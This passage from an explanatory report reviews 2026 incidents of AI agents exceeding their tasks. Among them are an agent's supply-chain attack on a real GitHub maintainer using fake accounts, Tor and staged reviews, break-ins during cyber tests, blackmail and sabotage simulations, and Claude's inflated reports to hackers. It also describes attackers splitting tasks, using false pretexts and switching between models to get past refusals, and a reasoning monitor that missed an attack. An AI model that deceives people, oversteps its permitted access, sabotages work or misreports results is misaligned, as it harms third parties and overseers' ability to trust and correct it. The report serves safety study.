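OpenAI has since extended the automatic monitoring of its models' reasoning to more of its research. It says the current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. But staff also had an alert on 27 June, and it made no difference. OpenAI's new rule for responding to alerts may therefore matter more than the extended monitoring. If the teams can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity.

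### What the outside investigators could check

The three investigators spent six days on OpenAI's premises. They had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, so they gave most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents could work through long records quickly, which helped the investigators understand the attack. OpenAI supplied the computing credits for this, worth about $400,000, but METR took no payment. METR says that a similar investigation would have been completely infeasible in the time without AI help.

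The analysis agents made errors that went unnoticed for some time, and they tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack. METR saw no case of it lying in its analysis but could not rule this out.

The figures for scale are fairly reliable. METR's agents traced 93 of 100 random messages from the board to the exact action that had produced each one. The account of motives is less reliable because it depends more on the analysis agents' judgement. OpenAI also limited METR to thirty verbatim excerpts of reasoning, so many of the published examples are paraphrases.

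OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where the report notes it. METR stands by its findings but admits it was conscious of not wanting to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future. On the LessWrong forum, a commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* objected to OpenAI's terms and called for the kind of access the US transport safety board has after a crash.

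METR did not examine how the behaviour arose in training, whether the agents would have done something worse, or how well OpenAI responded. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR thinks a full investigation could take weeks or months and should cover the first two questions and whether the developer's remedies address the causes. Until someone outside OpenAI investigates this, the claim that training strengthened these tendencies rests on the company's own analysis.

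## How often agents exceed their task: tests and reviews of 2026

The attack on Hugging Face was one event, so it can't show how often agents exceed their task. Two weeks later the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, had its own incident and published a count. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity test. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 actions on the live internet that AISI had not approved.

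### The British test

AISI tested seven models on two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks built for practising attacks. Each agent had to find a protected piece of data. AISI gave the agents open internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. Unlike OpenAI's agents, they didn't have to break out of anything to reach the internet. AISI also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, as in OpenAI's test.

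Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model with strong hacking skills that is available only to approved organisations, took 17 of the 19 actions. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. The last column below gives the 95% confidence interval for each underlying rate, assuming the runs were independent.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned action | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
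| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 11–35% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 0.5–15% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0–8% |
| All | 122 | 10 | 8% | 4–14% |

The overall figure of 8% depends heavily on the share of runs AISI gave to Mythos 5. The clean record of the other five models is also weaker evidence than it looks, because they had only 44 runs between them.

The runs were not fully independent either. One agent left public messages on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, offering to work with other agents on the same challenge. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that a Mythos 5 agent also leaked its own GitHub login so that others could use it. Later agents found and used this material, so some runs made misbehaviour in others more likely, which makes the true intervals wider.

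The instructions for some runs mistakenly put the network that led to the intended solution off limits. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Mythos 5 got such instructions in ten runs and tried the forbidden route in seven. These runs resemble the impossible tasks in OpenAI's test, but faulty instructions can't fully explain the behavior, because AISI also found that agents went outside the task when they had everything they needed to solve it properly.

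Willison found it "entirely unsurprising" that agents with open internet access and no classifiers attacked real targets. AISI accepts part of the criticism. It had judged the risk of internet access acceptable for earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough. It also had not told the agents to avoid social engineering, because it was not clear that models with alignment training needed that instruction. OpenAI was less forgiving of its own model, saying that both of the agent's actions used the internet in ways the prompt had forbidden, according to Henrys in *Anthropic AI agent created fake human identities*.

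### A maintainer under pressure

In the worst run, Mythos 5 tried to solve the challenge by permitted means and failed. It noticed that a machine in the simulated network regularly contacted GitHub, and it searched there for the software that machine used. It chose a project unrelated to the test. It reasoned that if it could get malicious code into that project, the target machine would install it, a method security researchers call a supply-chain attack.

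The agent used the anonymity network Tor to get around GitHub's sign-up checks, opened an account and submitted a pull request containing the malicious code. It researched the project's maintainers and wrote to them under invented names. It also hid instructions for AI coding assistants in a bug report.

A member of the public opened the code in an isolated environment and warned everyone that it was malware. The agent denied this. It then used another fake account to claim that someone else had reviewed the code and found nothing wrong, and thanked that account for its independent verification. A summary of the agent's reasoning, which Willison reproduces from AISI's technical report, shows that it timed the fake review to look like independent feedback. XenoSpectrum reports that when a reviewer pointed out problems, the agent called them an honest mistake, appeared to correct them, and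 tried to put the malicious code back in.

The maintainer refused to approve the change. The agent was still trying when it reached its token limit, about 34 hours into the run. The unsanctioned actions began on 25 July. On the morning of 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring flagged the Tor traffic, and staff stopped all the runs within an hour. AISI found no resulting harm, but it says that in several cases the outcome depended on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier.

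A model that only answers could have written the malicious code and the emails, but a person would have had to open the accounts, send the messages and answer each objection with new lies. Anyone who did all that would be attacking the project on purpose. In this run the agent took these steps itself, although nobody wanted the attack.

Scientific American reports that AISI considered this its clearest example of an agent using sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour against a real person without specific instructions to do so.

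### Hard to turn back

Two analyses of the incident came out on 23 October. In Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), researchers replayed the worst run. They restarted the model from a chosen point in the record, sometimes after editing what it could see, and watched what it did next.

Mythos 5 went ahead with the attack in 83% of replays that started just before it. Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* (2026) reports rates of 0–13% for three other models under similar conditions. Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026) reports that Mythos 5's rate fell from 83% to 13% when researchers edited its notes at the starting point of the replays to say that its actions could harm real people.

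Once the attack was under way, the model stopped on its own in only 2% of replays, and in only 5% when researchers added explicit evidence that it was dealing with real developers. Anthropic calls this momentum. After several steps, the agent treated the plan as sound because of its own progress notes, and it discounted later signs of harm.

AISI's own analysis (2026) reached a similar result. Kumari reports that the model continued after AISI had repeatedly told it that its targets were real people with no part in the test. When asked whether continuing would do harm, it often agreed that it would, then continued. According to iTnews, the original records show that the agent at one point decided GitHub was "genuinely real" but still treated the developers as part of the exercise.

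These percentages describe one transcript restarted from particular points, so 83% is not the chance that Mythos 5 will attack somebody on a new task. The difference between early and late warnings is more useful, because it suggests that a safeguard should stop a bad plan at its first step, and that after that it is better to end the run from outside than to reason with the agent.

### Anthropic's own review

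Anthropic began reviewing its own tests on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. Across six of these runs, Claude broke into the systems of three real organisations. Irregular, a company that builds such tests for several AI developers, had provided all the environments. Claude was told in the prompts that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

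- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose website shared a name with the fictional target. In four runs it took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a booby-trapped package on PyPI, the public registry for software written in the Python language. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One of them belonged to a security company, and Claude used the credentials it captured there to get further in.
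- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it realised that the company was real.

In July, Anthropic called these incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had repeatedly described the internet they could reach as a simulation. In a fuller assessment on 9 September, Anthropic (2026) said it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude said it believed. It now blames biased reasoning, in which the model interprets the evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and recklessness, a willingness to risk harm to finish the task.

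Some of the evidence for biased reasoning comes from an experiment in which researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the results of its own commands one at a time, without the earlier context. The copies were much more likely to recognise a real system than the agent had been during the attack. In other replays, researchers made it clearer that the environment was real. Mythos 5 then admitted more often that it might do harm, but it mostly carried on and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

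The September assessment also weakens the July report's most encouraging finding, that the newest of the three models had stopped by itself. When Anthropic replayed that run, the model kept attacking in most of the new attempts, so its restraint may have been luck, and a single run, good or bad, is weak evidence of how a model tends to behave.

### Two rates that don't compare

Three incidents in 141,006 runs is a rate of about 0.002%. AISI's figure of 8% is nearly 4,000 times higher, but most of that gap is not due to how the models behaved.

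AISI counted any action outside the scope of the test, successful or not, while Anthropic counted break-ins at real organisations. By Anthropic's standard, AISI's 122 runs might contain no incidents, since the attacks failed, or one, if an agent's brief access to the test environment of the person checking its code counts. Counting runs instead of incidents doubles Anthropic's rate to 0.004%.

AISI and Anthropic also divided by different totals. All of AISI's agents had the internet and permission to use it. Anthropic's 141,006 runs were those in which Claude might have had access, which must include many where it never did. In August, Anthropic found that its search had missed some transcripts, and these contained a fourth incident, from January 2026, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including many that had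 nothing to do with hacking. Claude read the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and the search found no further cases as severe. Seven runs in 481 million is about one in 69 million. Widening the search had lowered the rate roughly 3,000-fold since July, without any change in the models' behaviour.

Neither figure is a rate for ordinary use. Some differences make the tests look worse than normal work, and others make them look better. The tests look worse partly because few customers ask an agent to break into a network, and partly because the tests ran without classifiers that customers would normally have. Anthropic found that the cyber classifiers on its public model Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three incidents it studied closely, and that the classifiers in Claude Code's auto mode would have blocked two of them.

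Internet access and detection could have the opposite effect. Many agents in ordinary use are online all day with real accounts, so they can reach a stranger's system without a misconfiguration. AISI's staff reviewed all 122 runs, but nobody examines customers' sessions that closely. Anthropic tested a monitor built to read a model's reasoning for signs of recklessness. It would have missed the PyPI attack because Mythos 5's reasoning led the monitor, as well as the model, to conclude that the internet was simulated.

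No developer has published a usable incident rate. Such a rate would need one definition of an incident, a count of the occasions on which an agent could have caused one, and measurement with the safeguards that customers actually have.

### Incidents that came to light late

Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) lists several cases that the public learned of long after they happened. On 18 June, an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced it on 24 September and complained that OpenAI had taken too long to reveal it. The portal held aggregate figures on health spending, and the government said the agent had not accessed any personal information.

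Google's Gemini broke into three companies in May during a test of its hacking ability. It guessed passwords in one case and found credentials in a public code repository in the other two. Google confirmed this on 18 September, after the Wall Street Journal asked about it. Meta had disclosed in August that one of its models reached the internet during a test and hacked another company.

Irregular ran the tests in both the Google and Meta cases. Its spokesperson said Meta's case came from the same test environment fault that Anthropic had disclosed a week earlier. OpenAI has also reported that a misconfiguration at Irregular put its agents online by mistake. The problems affected four developers, which suggests that the tendency to exceed a task is not limited to one company's models, but the four containment failures were not independent.

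One case in the list did not involve hacking. In July, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, make up example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. The model submitted a form on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, saying it might have information on a case. The site marked the tip as spam, and it never reached the police. A passive model could have suggested the same bad example but could not have submitted the form.

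India's computer emergency response team, CERT-In, issued an advisory on 15 October after AI developers told it that their agents had reached live systems in the country. The Indian Express describes two cases. In one, agents working on research material from an American company got into the systems of a Noida firm that did back-office work for the company. In the other, agents found an enterprise's passwords stored in plain text. CERT-In did not name the developers, but a senior official told the newspaper they were OpenAI and Anthropic.

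None of the affected Indian organisations had noticed, and neither had the two victims that Anthropic was able to reach in July. Hugging Face did detect its intruders, but it appears to be the exception. If victims seldom notice, the number of known incidents depends mainly on which developers search their own records and report what they find, and a developer that has never searched would appear to have the safest agents.

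CERT-In advises developers to enforce an agent's limits through technical network controls instead of relying on instructions to the model, and to stop an agent automatically when it accesses a system or credential without authorization. Automatic stopping would suit Mythos 5, because it rarely stopped when researchers only told it the truth.

### What "tens of thousands" might mean

In the Axios article *Scoop*, Mills (2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents. The number came from unnamed sources. It covered actions that outside evaluators would consider problematic, from hijacking websites and escaping sandboxes to creating message boards and trying to avoid monitors.

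Such a list mixes very different incidents. Some occurred in red-team exercises, which provoke misbehaviour on purpose, and some were failed attempts. Most are not known to have done any harm. An agent that tries to get past an access restriction in a sealed test would count the same as one that enters a government portal.

The total also means little without the number of test runs, which Mills's sources put in the hundreds of thousands or more at each company. According to Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 5.5, the model tried to escape a sandbox in 1.5% of adversarial test runs where the task could not be solved any other way. At that rate, a million such runs would produce 15,000 incidents, all in tests designed to provoke them.

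The number still deserves some weight. Some of the incidents happened in the real world, the sources expected the total to grow, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that the company's review had been slower than it would have liked. But the number is better evidence of how much the companies have to investigate than of how dangerous their agents are.

### The simulations of 2025 and the charge that they were contrived

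Before 2026, the best-known evidence that agents might take harmful actions came from Anthropic's 2025 "agentic misalignment" simulations. In the most famous one, a model handling email for a fictional company learned from the messages that an executive was about to shut it down and that he was having an affair. Models from several developers threatened to expose the affair unless he called off the shutdown. Other scenarios gave models the chance to commit corporate espionage or let someone die.

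Critics objected that the set-up was contrived. They argued that the high rates of blackmail were little evidence of how models would behave in real offices, because the researchers had placed the secret where the model would find it and left it few harmless ways to achieve its goal.

The live cases partly answer this. In AISI's test, the agent found the GitHub maintainer and invented the fake reviewers on its own. Nobody had written him into the test or planted a temptation to deceive him. It is no longer plausible that models deceive and coerce people only when a researcher has scripted the opportunity.

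The live cases don't support the most alarming part of the 2025 scenario, in which the model acts against its own user to save itself. Anthropic found no goal beyond the assigned task in any of its incidents, and Infobae reports the same conclusion about the GitHub run. Most of the live cases also came from tests with artificial features, such as missing safeguards and sometimes an unsolvable task.

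The closest case to the blackmail scenario outside a test involved an OpenClaw agent known as MJ Rathbun. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes how a maintainer of matplotlib, a popular Python library, rejected the agent's code. The agent then published a personal attack on him to get him to accept it, though its own survival was not at stake.

The new simulations by Lynch and colleagues show how much such results depend on researchers searching for them. In one, a model working as a research agent objects to an experiment the team has decided to run. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 of 20 runs and hid what it had done in 11 of them. In one run it replaced the experiment's key data with zeros and reported success. The other 11 models hid their interference in only one of 220 runs, though many openly blocked or changed the experiment without permission.

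Eleven runs out of 20 is 55%, with a 95% interval of about 34–74%. Lynch and colleagues warn against ranking models by such figures, because they adjusted the scenario until it worked on a few models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, and a different version might have worked on another model. Anthropic has since reported substantial progress on the original blackmail tests, but a low score on a famous test is weaker evidence than one on a new test.

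### Are newer models better behaved?

The evidence on how often agents exceed their task is mixed. Anthropic built a simulation of its PyPI incident in which the challenge could not be solved within the permitted scope. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 misbehaved in about 30%.

On 28 September OpenAI delayed the release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because its researchers had raised safety concerns. Associated Press reports that the company described large gains in completing tasks, which it had to weigh against unauthorised behaviour. Without a rate for that behaviour, nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the model behaves this way more often than its predecessors did. According to Kumari, AISI found that models other than Mythos 5 also carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulated tests.

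Anthropic thinks its models may have improved because of better alignment training, and found that more of this training reduced biased reasoning. According to XenoSpectrum, AISI can't rule out that the newer models were careful because they recognised that they were being tested.

Recognising a test can also make a model behave worse. Mythos 5 justified its attack by saying it was in a simulation, and Anthropic's newer models took harmful actions in the replication only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. An agent that attacks a target it correctly believes to be fake has done nothing wrong. But it would be dangerous if it reached that belief too easily, and a test in a simulation can't show whether it does.

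AISI no longer enables internet access by default in its cyber tests. This protects people like the GitHub maintainer, but it means future figures on how often agents exceed their task will come mostly from simulations, where it is hardest to know what an agent would do to a real person.

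## Agents used by attackers: the GTG-1002 espionage campaign, 2025

In September 2025, Anthropic found that hackers were using its coding agent, Claude Code, to attack about thirty organisations. Here people chose the targets and wanted the agents to get in, whereas nobody had told OpenAI's agents to break into Hugging Face. Some safeguards that help with a careless agent are useless in such a case. Human approval, for example, didn't protect the targets, because the hackers themselves reviewed the agent's work and approved its most important steps.

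### What Anthropic reported

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group that the company calls GTG-1002. The group targeted large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions but did not name the victims.

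The group had built a program that gave jobs to many copies of Claude and kept track of the attack. It divided the work into small technical tasks that looked harmless one at a time, such as scanning a server or checking whether a password worked. The operators also told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences. Logan Graham, who leads Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, testified under oath that the group spread the tasks over many accounts, which made it harder to see that they belonged together (House Committee on Homeland Security, *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape*, 2026).

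A person began each attack by entering a target. Claude then mapped the target's systems, looked for weaknesses and wrote code to exploit them. Once inside, it collected passwords, tried them on other systems, and sorted the data it found by intelligence value. It kept notes so that another operator could take over or resume an interrupted attack.

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work. People approved the move from mapping a target's systems to breaking into them, the use of stolen passwords, and the final choice of data to take. In its shorter web summary, Anthropic counts perhaps four to six such decisions per campaign. The company based its percentage on the pace, volume and pattern of activity. This may overstate the agent's share, because scanning a network can take hundreds of requests while a decision to break in takes only one.

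Graham testified that Anthropic detected the campaign within two weeks of the first confirmed attack. Its investigators spent the next ten days mapping the operation, banning accounts as they found them and notifying the affected organisations.

### Claude's false reports

Claude often overstated its results to its operators. It claimed to have passwords that did not work, and presented publicly available information as an important discovery. The operators therefore had to check everything it reported, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

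Checking Claude's work reduces how much one person can oversee. If people do 10% of the work, one operator can run an attack that would otherwise need ten people (1 ÷ 0.1), but if checking raises that share to 20%, the operator can replace only five (1 ÷ 0.2). Graham preliminarily estimated that Claude did the work of a ten-person team under one operator, which matches the higher of these two figures.

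### What the ability to act added

In CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, described how misuse changed over 2025. In March, hackers were copying text out of chatbot conversations to build malware or deceptive emails. After Claude Code came out, they used it to write their programs faster. By September, GTG-1002 had Claude Code carrying out the attacks.

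A hacker using a chat model can get advice on which command to try next, but still has to run it, read the result and ask another question. Better advice lets a group of hackers do more per hour, but the number of targets it can attack still depends on how many hours its skilled members can work. An agent runs the commands and reads the results itself.

Anthropic gives two examples of how the time was divided between Claude and the human operator. In one, Claude worked for one to four hours to find and exploit a weakness, and the operator spent two to ten minutes on review. In the other, Claude worked through a database for two to six hours, and the operator spent five to twenty minutes on review. Across both examples, Claude worked for 3 to 10 hours and the operator for 7 to 30 minutes.

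Suppose each target takes six hours of work by hand, or twenty minutes of supervision if an agent does the work. An operator attacking thirty targets by hand would need 180 hours, or four and a half working weeks. An operator running thirty agents at once would need ten hours and could finish in two days.

This comparison leaves out the time people spent building the framework, which Klein called the hardest part of the system. If that took 400 hours, the group would have to attack about 71 targets before it saved any time overall, because each target saves 5 hours and 40 minutes. But the skilled work moves from the attack to building the framework, which the group has to do only once, and anyone who gets a finished copy saves time from the first target.

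After that, an attacker is limited mainly by the cost of computing and by access to a capable model, which developers can partly control. Graham pointed out that Anthropic could detect and stop the attackers because they had to use an American company's system. He used this to argue for keeping advanced AI chips from China, so that Chinese groups would not have equally good models of their own. Anthropic has a commercial interest in that policy, but the point about detection is sound, because a developer can't close the account of someone who runs a model on their own computers.

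A system that only answers questions could also have contributed to this harm, and a well-funded espionage service could have hired more hackers to follow its advice. The agent therefore amplified an existing risk. Agents make the biggest difference to groups that could not have afforded a ten-person team.

### What outsiders could check

Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, complained that the report contained no indicators of compromise. These are technical traces, such as an attacker's network addresses, that organisations can look for in their own records. Klein told CyberScoop that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research laboratories and others that had agreements with it. This may have helped those organisations defend themselves, but everyone else had to take the account on trust.

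Jen Easterly, a former director of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attacks but noted that nobody outside the company could tell which tasks AI had really accelerated, how often people had stepped in, or how reliable the results were. Graham added a little detail a month later, testifying that most of the attempted intrusions had failed and that the group had used no fundamentally new techniques. Those admissions make the account more believable, but they also came from Anthropic.

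Anthropic also corrected its summary the day after publishing it. The first version said Claude made thousands of requests per second. The corrected version says it made thousands of requests in total at the peak of the attack, often several per second, a rate that ordinary scanning software can easily match.

Beaumont's other objection was that the attackers used familiar tools for which defences already existed. Anthropic agrees that the tools were familiar; they were overwhelmingly open-source programs for testing security. Experts disagree about how much Claude added to them. In Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack*, Katerina Mitrokotsa, a cybersecurity professor at the University of St. Gallen, argues that existing scripts could have achieved similar efficiency. Mike Wilkes, who teaches at Columbia and New York University,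 calls the attacks themselves trivial but considers it a real change that an AI largely coordinated them.

Mitrokotsa's argument is convincing for scanning networks and testing passwords, which scripts have done for decades. It is less convincing for writing an exploit for a newly found weakness, or for deciding which stolen documents an intelligence service would want. A script can do these only if somebody has anticipated the case. Anthropic has not published how much of the 80–90% was work of each kind.

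The attribution to China is also hard to check, though it makes little difference to what the agents could do. As evidence, Graham cited the network the hackers used to hide, their choice of targets, and a work schedule with Chinese lunch breaks and public holidays. A spokesman for China's foreign ministry said the country does not support hacking, according to *Security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks*. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, thought it odd that state hackers would choose a closely monitored American model, and suggested they wanted people to notice.

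### A simulated network with no defenders

Some of the researchers who doubted Anthropic's account said that agents could not yet complete multi-step tasks without human input, an objection that became outdated within five months.

AISI also tests models on a simulated company network called The Last Ones. The agent has to complete 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking data from a protected internal database. It must steal credentials, move between machines and work out how unfamiliar programs function. AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

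AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that in May a newer version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished in 3 of 10. With so few attempts, the 95% intervals for the two Mythos results are wide, about 11–60% and 31–83%, so luck could explain the rise. The newer version also finished a second simulated network, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, which is stronger evidence of improvement because no model had finished it before.

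Models also did better with more computing. AISI let each attempt use up to 100 million tokens, and models were still making progress as they approached that limit. *The Last Ones* has become a standard test of this effect, and *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) tracks how many of the test's nine milestones agents reach as they get more computing. An attacker can therefore make up for some lack of skill by paying for longer runs.

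AISI sells no models and ran these tests itself, so its evidence is much more independent than Anthropic's report. But the tests are weak evidence of how the agents would perform against well-defended targets. AISI gave the agents initial access to the network, nobody tried to stop them, and they faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems once it had access, but says it can't tell whether the model would succeed against strong defences.

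A rough calculation shows how much a defender could lower the agent's success rate. If the agent must complete all 32 steps and has the same independent chance of success at each, it needs about a 98.4% chance per step to finish 60% of the time (0.6 to the power of 1/32). If a defender also had a 5% chance of catching the agent at each step, the agent would finish only about 12% of the time (0.6 × 0.95³²). Longer runs give a defender more chances to catch the agent, just as they give an agent more chances to make mistakes in ordinary work.

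Real steps differ in difficulty and in how easily they are detected, so 12% is only an illustration. It is also less reassuring when the attacker has many targets. A group that attacked thirty such networks, and did not mind which ones it got into, could expect three or four successes.

### Criminal campaigns of 2026

Criminals no longer need to build a framework as GTG-1002 did. CERT-In described an October 2026 campaign in which attackers seeking money used publicly available AI attack frameworks against Indian organisations. This was separate from the cases in which developers' agents entered Indian systems without orders. The Indian Express reports that the tools cut the time between first access and serious damage from several days to a few hours, so a company that reviews its security alerts the next morning would be too late. CERT-In also saw several agents work simultaneously for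 hours or days towards one attacker's objectives.

CERT-In does not sell security products, and it was describing attacks on real organisations. But it did not name them, so outsiders can't check its account or judge the victims' defences. Some of those defences were probably weak, since organisations that had not properly fixed the flaws after a first intrusion suffered another within days, sometimes a larger one.

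A week later, the cybersecurity start-up Straiker reported that a criminal group called CyberCartel had used agents against more than 400 financial institutions in Latin America. The group had been active since at least 2012 and had previously worked mostly by hand and with fixed scripts. DonanımHaber's *Hackerlar yapay zekayı kullanarak yüzlerce bankayı hedef aldı* reports that the group's new system was built on PentAGI, an open-source framework for automated security testing.

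The group divided the work among models from different companies. According to SBS's *AI 에이전트, 중남미 금융사 400곳 자동 해킹*, xAI's Grok gathered information about targets, four agents running on Claude looked for the best way in, and another Claude model directed the operation. Like GTG-1002, the group claimed to be carrying out legitimate tests. If Claude still refused a task, the system passed it to Moonshot AI's Kimi. If Kimi refused too, the system used attack code the group had written in advance.

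This arrangement makes it harder for developers to prevent misuse by controlling access to their models. Anthropic revoked the credential the group was using, which closed one route to Claude, but an attacker with several models can continue with the others. If one model refuses a task, the attacker may just give it to another.

The evidence that the attacks succeeded is thin. Straiker found a database of 4,493 records, including 903 account numbers, according to Infobae's *Investigan a un grupo vinculado con México que usó Claude y Grok* (2026). That would average about two account numbers for each of the 400 institutions targeted, so the database does not show hundreds of deep break-ins. Straiker did not name the institutions or say how many the group had entered or how much money it took. Tom's Hardware claims in the headline of *CyberCartel hacking gang used Claude and Grok AI agents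 to automate attacks* that the group stole passwords from more than 400 institutions, but Business Today correctly points out that 400 is the number targeted.

The Information, a technology news site, examined records of data stolen from one institution. The records are some independent evidence of a theft, but they can't confirm how large the campaign was or how much of it the agents carried out. Straiker also has a commercial reason to make the threat look large.

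Better-supported evidence comes from earlier attacks in the same region. The security company Trend Micro had been tracking a group it calls SHADOW-AETHER-040. Other researchers then described hackers who had broken into government bodies with help from an AI agent, and published indicators of compromise. Trend Micro compared these with its own records and confirmed that the hackers were the same group, a kind of check that Beaumont could not make on GTG-1002.

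From April 2026, Trend Micro also followed a similar campaign against financial organisations in Brazil. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' research team, tracks two clusters of attacks in Latin America that relied on AI for coordination, one of them against Brazil's financial sector. Both companies sell protection against cyberattacks, but they have seen agents used against real organisations, and Trend Micro reports that some attackers stole data. Unit 42 says the Brazilian attackers looked for vulnerable web servers, so these successes don't show that agents can beat strong defences.

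### Twelve hours to get into Anthropic

The best evidence about a well-defended target comes from an attack on Anthropic. Cathedral, a start-up that develops cyber operations for the US military and government, was looking for weaknesses under Anthropic's bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders who report them. TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours* reports that Cathedral's researchers tried for a few days and failed. They then used AI agents, which got in within 12 hours through flaws in business software from another company.

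The agents reached meeting transcripts, internal messages, and information on salaries and job offers. Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had accessed data in a limited set of its sales, personnel and IT systems, including contact details for some customers and partners. It said Cathedral had not reached the company's source code or model weights, the files that make up a trained model.

Both sides agree that Cathedral got in, so this account is better supported than Straiker's. It also answers part of the question AISI's tests left open, because Anthropic had people and software watching for intruders. Anthropic says its monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day. By then the agents had seen confidential material.

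The comparison between people and agents is less certain. The 12-hour figure and the account of earlier failed attempts come from Cathedral, which benefits if its agents look impressive. Its researchers may also have learned things in those first days that helped the agents. Anthropic, which accuses Cathedral of breaking the programme's rules by not disclosing everything it did, also has reasons to describe the damage as limited. A fairer test would have people and agents attack several companies that had agreed to take part, with the same information and time.

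## Finding and repairing software flaws: the AI Cyber Challenge, 2025, and after

Cathedral's agents got into Anthropic through flaws in another company's software. The owner of a program can use the same skill to find and repair its flaws before an attacker exploits them. From 2023 to 2025, the US defence research agency DARPA ran a contest, the AI Cyber Challenge, to see whether AI systems could do this without human help.

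### Planted flaws in real software

Each system had to find vulnerabilities, flaws that let someone do what they should not be able to do, and write patches to repair them. DARPA had run a similar contest from 2014 to 2016. According to *ATLANTIS* (2025), a paper on the system that won the newer contest, the earlier one used simplified programs on an artificial computer architecture. The newer contest used real programs that matter to infrastructure and health care. These programs were open source, which means anyone can read and reuse their code.

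Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), several of whom had competed, analyse the final in *SoK* using the organisers' records and the systems' code. The organisers planted 63 flaws across 24 programs, the largest of which had 4.9 million lines of code. They based most of the flaws on old ones but wrote them by hand, so that a language model couldn't simply recall the answer from its training data. The systems had to search a whole program in 16 of the 48 scored challenges and examine a recent change to a program in the other 32.

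A system could earn up to two points for a proof, meaning an input that makes the program crash or misbehave, and up to six for a working patch. Patches earned more because they save developers more time. Systems that submitted many wrong answers lost part of their score.

Seven of 42 teams reached the final in August 2025. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that their systems found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%). In the semi-final a year earlier, systems found 37% and patched 25%; DARPA (2024) gives the counts as 22 and 15. Some of the improvement may come from a change in the rules, since teams in the final could manage their own computing and no longer had to work inside the organisers' restricted set-up.

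The totals for the final combine the results of seven systems, so they overstate what any one system could do. The runner-up, Trail of Bits (2025), found 28 flaws and patched 19.

The systems also found flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA counted 18 of these at the time, with patches for 11. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25, in ten programs, with patches for 12. Every team found at least one.

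Teams took 45 minutes on average to submit a patch. DARPA puts the cost at about $152 per task, but its *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* also counts a proof or a correct verdict on a bug report as a task, so this is not the cost of a repair. Trail of Bits spent $39,600 on computing and language models in the final, or about $2,100 for each of its 19 patches. That is still within the range of rewards companies pay people for reporting flaws, but it excludes the cost of building the system, for which each finalist had received $2 million.

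The ranking is a poor guide to which system was best at security work, because several broke down. One challenge needed about a terabyte of disk space, and Zhang and colleagues think it probably disabled two of the leading systems. Another team's system ran out of memory early and produced little except more than 1,200 proofs of the same flaw.

### One system's cycle

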